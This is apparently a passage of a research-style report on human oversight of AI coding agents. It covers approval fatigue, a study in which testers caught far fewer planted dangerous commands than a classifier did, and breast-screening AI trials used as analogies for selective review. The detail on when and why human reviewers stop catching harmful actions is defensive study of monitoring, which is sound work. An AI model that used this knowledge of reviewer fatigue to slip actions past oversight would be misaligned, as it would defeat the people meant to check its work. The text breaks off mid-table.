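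A detection rate can also fall for at least two reasons. If reviewers are tired, the owner should send fewer requests. If they have stopped looking because they gain nothing by it, planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them should help, but the planted errors would add to a tired reviewer's load. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by planting errors at random points in a session and independently varying the number of requests, the time of day and the bonus. As a simpler first step, Turan proposes measuring how real reviewers' reliability changes as requests accumulate and using that curve instead of the assumed one.

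## Experiments on how well people review AI work

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires of approval prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic published measurements from real people, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic also tested auto mode, the classifier that can check Claude Code's actions in place of a person, on the same commands.

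| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89.0%.

### What the person added

Together, the classifier and the tester detect 89.6%, which is 76 percentage points more than the tester alone but only slightly more than the classifier alone. The tester caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%). With so few catches, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, but even 11% would raise the combined rate only to about 90.2%.

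If the invented coding agent, with its 20 harmful actions a day, first ran every action past such a classifier, about 2.2 harmful actions a day would get through. A person who reviewed everything the classifier allowed would stop one of them roughly every nine days. This would prevent about 57 in damage a day, but the reviews would cost nearly 1,000 a day. Even if the person never blocked a sound action, the reviews would pay for themselves only if a harmful action did about 8,600 in damage instead of 500. Reviewing a few kinds of action that could do great damage could still be worthwhile, and Anthropic recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

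### How far the result carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The set-up may also have raised or lowered the testers' detection rate. They had none of their own work to lose, and someone who knows a command will run in a test environment may approve a deletion they would refuse at their job. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a subtle one.

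The published comparison gives no false rejection rates. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so we can't tell from detection rates alone which reviewer better distinguished dangerous commands from sound ones. Claude Code users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused sound commands at that rate, their sensitivity $d'$ was about 0.8, compared with 2.5 for the invented reviewer. If they refused 13.6% of sound commands, they did no better than chance.

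Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier's 89% depends on how it handled those, and the large number of testers makes the figure look more certain than it is.

Early in a session, the testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they caught about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If the command appeared at a fixed time, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then would be the quickest ones, and they may have been reading less from the start. The 5% would then be the rate for hasty testers and would not show how 50 prompts affect an average person. The late group was also fairly small. If detection in the middle of a session was between 5% and 17%,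 the late group had at most about 300 testers, because a larger group would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%.

### Reviewing finished code

An approval prompt shows a single command, but people who review finished work have to decide what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the code, and the participant decided when it was ready. In each round, one task's code was correct, one had a silent defect that the built-in checks didn't detect, and one visibly failed the checks, with a comment explaining why. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

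Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They saw their first-round results between rounds, and one said that failing a task made him suspect a trap in the later ones. Two thirds of the tasks contained an error, far more than most people meet at work, so these rates may be higher than usual. The rate also depended on the defect, ranging from 8% in the hardest task to 75% in the easiest.

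Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely changed between rounds, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though participants had just seen which of their solutions had failed.

Most of them did check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

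| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In the second round, participants checked about as often as before, but more of their tests targeted the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, but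 the difference suggests that a careful review takes much longer than a quick one.

Participants in the study may also have become more careful for a short time after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the second group had only six people. The two groups also add up to 13 fixes, while the paper reports an overall detection rate after a visible failure of 40%, or 14 of 35. When the silent defect came before the round's visible failure, the rate was 39%. If the extra care had just worn off, detection should have returned to about that level instead of falling to 9%, so chance or the particular people in the small group may explain part of the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

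### Rarity, repetition and time on task

By the fiftieth prompt of a session, a reviewer has learned that dangerous commands are rare, has answered many similar prompts and has been working for some time. Each of these could make the reviewer less likely to notice a dangerous command. Anthropic's study can't separate their effects, but experiments on other tasks can partly do so.

#### Rarity

Most evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between rare targets (present in 1% to 30% of images) and common ones (40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. This threshold shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in people's ability to distinguish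 images with a target from those without. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, so the true average could be lower. In individual experiments, making targets rare has raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%.

A higher criterion is partly a sensible response. With $p$, $B$ and $D$ as before (the risk of harm, the cost of blocking a sound action and the damage from a harmful one), the criterion with the lowest expected cost in the standard version of signal detection theory is

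$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,B}{p\,D}.$$

For the invented reviewer, the best criterion is about 0.27 at a risk of 2% and 0.83 at a risk of 0.5%. Raising the criterion from 0.27 to 0.83 would lower detection from about 84% to 66%, but this would be justified if the risk fell to 0.5%, because many more of the alarms would otherwise be false. If the criterion rose to 1.0 while the risk was still 2%, detection would fall to 60% even though nothing justified the change.

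Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A programmer gets similar feedback each time they approve a command and it runs without trouble.

Rarity has this effect even when tiredness cannot explain it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 39 students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. Each student worked through 21 blocks in random order, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells in a block were cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells in blocks where those cells were rarer. In a second experiment, where 10% of the cells were cancerous, participants missed 51.1% of them.

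People's minds may also wander more when there is seldom anything to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of the rare targets to wandering attention. On this account, the reviewer has stopped taking in the evidence rather than started weighing it more strictly. A remedy would then have to restore attention, and asking the reviewer to be more suspicious would not be enough.

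#### Time on task

A vigilance decrement is a decline in the ability to detect targets as a session goes on. Researchers first observed it over 30 minutes in radar operators during the Second World War, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. Most later evidence comes from laboratories, where a miss harms nobody.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, looked for a decline in vigilance during real work. They used records of 360 experts reading mammograms from about 1.07 million women, of whom 0.82% had a cancer that screening detected. Across 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes, they found no statistically significant fall in the share of cancers detected. Reading time fell from 74 seconds per case to 55, and the share of women recalled for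 further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The data are observational, but in one arm of the original trial two experts had read each batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same fall in recalls and reading time, so the order of the patients doesn't explain the pattern.

The result doesn't exclude a small decline. If the trend is steady, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about 11% in the odds of detecting a cancer over 100 cases, or 21% over 200. But it excludes a decline as steep as the published curve used in FALCON, in which detection fell by about 15% in relative terms over 100 readings. The experts in the screening programme set their own pace and took breaks when they chose, whereas a programmer whose agent interrupts them every few minutes has much less control.

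#### Repetition

People can also become less accurate during a long, monotonous task even when the cases they need to catch are common. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) asked students to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each student made 1,000 decisions, judging each of 200 pairs five times, and half the pairs showed different people. Students correctly rejected just over 80% of the mismatched pairs at the start, but close to 50% by the end. They became worse at telling matches from mismatches and more inclined to say that two faces matched, much as a reviewer might drift towards approving everything.

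Half the pairs were mismatches, so the cause can't be that mismatches were rare. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of repetition and time spent, but five-minute breaks after every 200 decisions made no difference, so the cause wasn't tiredness that a short rest could relieve.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly said that they became less careful with approval prompts over time, clicked through familiar ones and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. Their accounts fit habituation, in which people respond less to a signal after seeing it many times, but can't show how much of the change comes from familiarity and how much from deadlines. The paper also warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, which is a problem for any system that treats them as permission to stop asking.

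Rarity is therefore the best-supported cause of missed errors. A better agent makes fewer errors, so its reviewers are more likely to miss each one.

### Planted errors as a remedy

If people miss errors because they expect few of them, planting extra errors should help them catch more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students searching for a letter among similar-looking ones. Most of the experiments had two possible targets, a T and an O, and each appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers mixed 50 extra trials, all containing a target, into 150 ordinary ones. The table shows how often students found the target in the ordinary trials only.

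| Experiment and target | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking experiment, both targets | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Final experiment, both targets | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Final experiment, the target planted in 80% of extra trials | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Final experiment, the target planted in 20% of extra trials | 66.9% | 69.9% (may be chance) |

False alarms stayed rare and did not increase. In another experiment, all the planted targets were of one kind, and people became no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking suggested this was because the planted targets drew people's gaze towards items that resembled them, without making people search more of the screen overall.

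Planting errors in agents' work has a serious limit, because reviewers may improve only at catching the kinds of error planted. If an owner plants only destructive deletions, reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but no better at noticing a command that uploads private data. The measured detection rate would then be too high, because it would be based only on the kind of error reviewers had learned to notice. An owner should plant many kinds of error, and occasionally a new kind to test how far reviewers' improvement carries over.

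In the final experiment, people benefited from planted targets even when nobody told them afterwards what they had missed, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing targets more often. Feedback still seemed to help with the kind of target planted less often, and the researchers recommend giving it.

Planted errors also take time to review. The experiments used one planted target for every three ordinary trials. If the gain of 5.7 percentage points carried over to the invented agent, planting at that rate would prevent about 0.57 of damage per action at a risk of 2%, while the extra reviews would take time worth 0.33. Below a risk of about 1.2%, the time spent would be worth more than the damage prevented. Letters on a screen are a poor model of shell commands, so this only shows that the two amounts could be similar.

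Airports have tested screeners with planted errors for years. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with the system detected more threats than airports without it, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Epping and colleagues tried a related change outside the laboratory, on DiagnosUs, a crowdsourcing platform where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. The platform mixes images with known answers into the real ones and gives users feedback on the known ones. The researchers randomly divided users into groups, and 290 people took part. In every group, 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells, while the share among images with known answers was either 20% or 50%.

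When 20% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the costs. For the invented agent, each extra percentage point of detection saves 100 a day and each extra point of false rejection costs 196, so detection would have to rise about twice as much as false rejection for the change to be worthwhile.

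### More reviewers, or a different question

A group of reviewers may do no better than one when targets are rare. In the blood-cell experiment, when 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote of seven people missed more of the cancerous cells than a typical individual did, because most people missed them. Likewise, if the errors of Anthropic's testers were independent, a majority vote of three would catch about 5% of dangerous commands. Blocking a command whenever any of the three objected would catch about 35%, but it would also block more sound commands.

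Epping and colleagues got better results by asking how likely it was that a cell was cancerous instead of asking for a yes or no. They averaged nine people's answers and corrected the averages with the formula

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta,$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $f(p)$ the corrected one. The images with known answers determine $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They had already corrected each person's answers in the same way. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous, groups giving yes-or-no answers missed 28% of cancerous cells, while the corrected groups missed about 9% with false alarms of around 3%. Correcting individuals alone made things worse, with misses of around 60%, so the gain came from correcting the group's answer. Few owners could afford nine people for every command, but the method could suit a small number of costly decisions.

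Other attempts to reduce misses of rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues list more recent failures, such as showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

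Researchers did eliminate the effect by asking people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. People then found rare targets as reliably as common ones. But this question makes people pick an item in every image, even when there is no target. When a later study also asked whether the chosen item was a target, people again missed rare targets more often.

### Breaks, rotation and redesigned prompts

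Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding friction to make them think. They base these proposals on earlier research but do not test them on people who oversee agents. The closest measurements are not encouraging. Besides the five-minute breaks, Alenezi and colleagues had students move to a different room after every 200 decisions, to imitate passport officers changing desks, but this did not stop the decline either. In an airport study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose when to rest detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20.

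In breast screening, experts recalled more patients after breaks, especially long ones. That effect might be useful for a reviewer who has drifted towards approving everything, but the experts showed no matching gain in cancers detected, so their extra recalls were mostly false alarms. None of these studies tested replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one, which could still help if the decline comes from the reviewer and not from the task.

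Changing what the prompt says has had mixed results. The approval screen in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) restates what the user asked for and shows what the proposed action would lead to when combined with earlier ones. People approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster with this screen than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so asking them whether the interface helped would have overstated its benefit.

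*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so that people don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky. Neither that idea nor the redesigned screens directly address the rarity of dangerous commands, because a clearer prompt only helps people recognise such a command if they are still reading the prompts.

Paying people more for finding rare targets may keep them looking. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. This gives some support to the bonuses for planted errors that Yin and colleagues derived mathematically. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect, so a bonus is unlikely to fully make up for an error's rarity.

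## Trials of selective human reading in breast cancer screening

Most of the experiments in the previous section followed students or hired testers for a session or two, while breast cancer screening provides evidence from working clinics and hundreds of thousands of women. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because the second sometimes catches a cancer the first missed. This is a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 second readings.

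Screening is also a good setting for testing whether fewer readings do harm. Cancers are rare, at about five or six per 1,000 women screened. If radiologists suspect one, they recall the woman for further tests, and a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If they miss one, a doctor often diagnoses it later as an interval cancer, meaning one found between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Cancer registries record these diagnoses, so researchers can count many of the misses. In Germany between 2011 and 2016, screening detected only about 70% of cancers, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

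Not every interval cancer is a reading mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases and none in the other 82.

### Simulations on stored scans

Researchers first tested selective reading on old scans with known outcomes. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a method they call decision referral. The AI scores each examination, clears those below a lower threshold as normal, flags those above an upper threshold as suspicious (the "safety net"), and leaves the rest to a radiologist. The table shows results from two German screening sites whose scans the AI had not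 seen in training, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations.

| Who decides | Examinations the AI correctly cleared | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Referral, AI clears the most | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Referral, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Referral, AI clears the fewest and flags the most | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

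The AI was worse than a radiologist overall, but it was more accurate than the radiologists on the cases where it was confident, so the two together did better than either alone. The last three rows differ in how they trade workload against error.

The simulation included only cancers that screening had found, so it could not show what happens to cancers that both original readers missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident suggestion from the AI. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study.

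Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, took a similar approach with CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an existing AI's output and when to defer to the usual clinical process. On data from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as hypothetical, since no clinic had used the system to make these decisions.

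The PRAIM study, described below, has since tested decision referral on a large scale in clinics. No randomised trial has tested CoDoC in breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's news article *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, whose headline misstates the trial's findings.

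### The MASAI trial

MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas, which they were supposed to turn on only after reading the image without them. The researchers told the radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

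Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's verdict, as is usual in the region. Seeing it may make a second reading less valuable than an independent one.

Lång and colleagues published a safety check on the first 80,033 women. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1. They also report how many cancers radiologists found at each level of risk:

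| AI score | Radiologists | AI marks | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The women who received two readings made up 7% of the group and had 85% of the cancers found. A second reading of everyone else would probably have found very few more cancers. If it had added the same proportion as in the meta-analysis, about 9%, it would have found three or four in some 37,000 readings.

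*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds data on interval cancers. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

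| | Standard double reading | AI-supported | Ratio, AI-supported to standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 52,872 | 53,043 | – |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 109,692 | 61,248 | 0.56 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1.9% (1.8–2.1) | 2.1% (2.0–2.2) | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 1.4% (1.3–1.6) | 1.5% (1.4–1.6) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
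| Recalled women who had cancer | 25.5% (22.9–28.3) | 30.5% (27.8–33.3) | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | – |

With the AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings than in the control group and found 338 cancers, compared with 262. They raised 772 false alarms, compared with 765. Detection was 20% higher with the AI in the safety check and 29% higher by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have been learning to work with the AI, though chance could also explain the change.

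#### What the interval cancers can show

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading would lead to many more interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The confidence interval extends to an increase of 18%, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. For every 10,000 women, an 18% increase would mean about three extra interval cancers, in exchange for about 9,200 fewer readings.

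Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) attributes a 12% reduction in interval cancers to the AI. That is the best estimate, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

The uncertainty is larger for reading errors. If only about a third of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, as in the Swiss study, an 18% rise in the total could reflect a rise of more than 50% in the visible ones. Nothing in the results suggests this happened, and the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89). But even a trial of 100,000 women gives only a rough measure of how many cancers radiologists overlooked.

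The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, so the extra cancers may be ones that the control group's radiologists will find at the next round, or ones that would never have caused harm. Finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding any other, but it exposes the woman to treatment she doesn't need.

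Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (early growths that have not invaded nearby tissue) than the control group, which is reassuring because those cancers are the most likely to be harmless. Later screening rounds should show how many of the extra cancers radiologists would have found later without AI.

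### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

PRAIM tested a version of decision referral in Germany's screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists reading the mammograms. Two radiologists read each examination, whether or not they used the AI. The AI tagged more than half of the examinations as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the AI judged one of the highly suspicious examinations normal, a warning prompted them to look again.

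Each radiologist chose, for each examination, whether to use the viewing software with the AI or their usual software, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination went into the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI.

Radiologists could see the normal tags in the list of examinations before choosing whether to use the AI. Some read the examinations tagged normal with the AI, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. The AI group therefore had a larger share of examinations tagged normal (59.4%, compared with 53.3% in the control group) and fewer cancers to find per examination. If using the AI had made no difference, and each tag had its overall cancer rate in both groups, the AI group would have had about 5.9 detected cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.7.

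Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They estimated the probability $e$ that a given pair of radiologists would use the AI on an examination with a given tag. They then weighted each examination read with the AI by $1-e$ and each one read without it by $e$. If a pair used the AI on 90 of 100 normal examinations, those 90 would each count as 0.1 and the other 10 as 0.9, so both groups would contribute a total of 9. Pairs who always or never used the AI contributed almost nothing.

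| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, weighted | Control group, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After weighting, detection was 17.6% higher with the AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (from 6.5% lower to 1.7% higher). Weighting more than doubled the gain in detection. It also reversed the direction of the difference in recalls, as the AI group recalled 16% more women in the unweighted data.

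The weights correct only for which radiologists read an examination and whether the AI tagged it as normal. If radiologists also moved the most suspicious of the remaining examinations to their usual software, the groups would still differ. The researchers checked for leftover bias by analysing an imaginary treatment that should have no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. The same problem would arise if an owner let programmers choose which commands an automatic checker handles and then compared incident rates.

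#### How radiologists used the AI's advice

PRAIM shows what radiologists did when they were free to ignore the AI, which Leibig and colleagues' simulation could not show. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some. The study had no follow-up data to show how many of the rejected warnings were correct.

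Radiologists gained much less by overruling the normal tags. In the AI group they recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of these women had cancer. Finding those 20 took about 310,000 readings.

The researchers therefore calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is another simulation, and it can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. PRAIM had not yet reported interval cancers, which would reveal some of them. In MASAI, too, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so neither study tested leaving any mammograms to the AI alone.

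In PRAIM, radiologists using the AI spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The examinations tagged normal made up 59% of the group but only about 46% of the reading time, if those averages apply to the whole group. MASAI counted readings but didn't measure time. Most of the readings it saved were of low-risk mammograms, so it may have saved less than 44% of reading time.

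### Fewer readings or better-informed readers

MASAI both removed the second reading for most women and gave radiologists scores, marks and an instruction about the riskiest cases. The control group had none of these changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

Removing a second reader is very unlikely to increase detection, so the extra cancers were probably found because readers saw the AI's scores and marks. This information probably more than made up for any cancers the missing readings would have found, though that number is unknown. A clinic that cut readings without showing the scores and marks could therefore detect fewer cancers. Showing them while keeping double reading might detect even more than MASAI did.

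Studies that changed the two things in different combinations help somewhat. Hernström et al. and Eisemann et al. report the results for the first two in their comparisons with earlier research.

| Study | Human readings with AI | What radiologists saw while reading | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish study | Two | AI support | 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | One, with the AI as second reader | Nothing from the AI | 4% more (0% to 9%) |
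| PRAIM | Two | Normal tags and warnings | 17.6% more (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| MASAI | One for most women | Scores and marks | 29% more (9% to 51%) |

The smallest gain came from the study that hid the AI's output from radiologists until the consensus meeting. This is consistent with the idea that most of the gain comes from showing radiologists that output. But the studies used different software in different populations, and the Spanish one compared women with a matched group from earlier years. A trial with four groups, combining one or two readings with hidden or visible AI output, could separate the effect of the number of readings from the effect of seeing the output.

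Lång and colleagues expected the marks to draw radiologists' attention to overlooked areas, and the scores to change how suspicious radiologists were. They hoped this would counter the rare-target effect in high-risk examinations and reduce false alarms in low-risk ones.

Radiologists in MASAI did not simply follow the AI: they recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite being instructed to recall them. However, Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists might come to rely on the AI too much over time.

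*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's routine screening programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and reading work fell by 33.5%. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to these results. Further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

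### What carries over to other kinds of review

MASAI is most relevant to work such as checking fraud alerts, where errors are rare, software can rank cases by risk, and specialists review them. An owner could reserve a second review for the riskiest cases and, as in MASAI, tell reviewers how risky each case is. The invented coding agent's reviewer now treats a 12% risk and a 0.2% risk alike, and should probably look much harder at the 12% risk.

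The radiologists' expertise matters when applying MASAI's results to other kinds of human review. Eleven of the trial's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and only those with more than two years of experience were allowed to read alone. A programmer who approves an AI system's commands between other tasks lacks comparable training and time set aside for review.

A mammogram also stays the same while it waits to be read. Radiologists can read it in a batch, send it to a colleague or discuss it at a meeting. An agent stops work until someone answers, and the files its command affects may change in the meantime. MASAI used one brand of mammography machine and one version of the AI, so a score of 10 had much the same meaning throughout. An update can change the ranking even in screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model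 for screen-reading of mammograms* found that a newer version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, so the improvement was in recognising cancers that radiologists already found. Coding agents get new tools and new kinds of work far more often than clinics replace their machines.

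The AI in these studies judges images it did not create. When an AI asks for approval, it has chosen the action and often written the description the reviewer reads, so its mistakes can affect both.

The follow-up in MASAI would be the hardest part to copy in other fields. Suppose an owner randomly split the invented agent's 1,000 daily actions between full review and selective review. If review caught 80% of harmful actions, about two a day would get through in the fully reviewed half. At that rate, it would take between six and seven weeks to accumulate as many misses as MASAI's control group had interval cancers, and the owner would also have to find them. Sweden has a cancer registry for that purpose, but the owner would later need to audit everything the agent did in both halves, including the actions that nobody reviewed.

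## What deployed systems show about approvals and interruptions

Coding agents have no record of outcomes comparable to Sweden's cancer registry. Most evidence about approvals in everyday use comes from the logs of companies that sell the agents. These logs record what users clicked, but rarely whether those decisions were right.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. When the agent asks users to approve a plan instead of a single command, they reject it 39% of the time.

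### What a 97% approval rate can mean

If a share $p$ of proposed actions are harmful, and users have a detection rate $H$ and a false rejection rate $F$, the share they refuse is

$$pH + (1-p)F.$$

Very different reviewers can produce the same 3%. In this invented table, each one faces 1,000 actions.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions | Detection rate | False rejection rate | Refusals | Harmful actions approved |
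|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 30 | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
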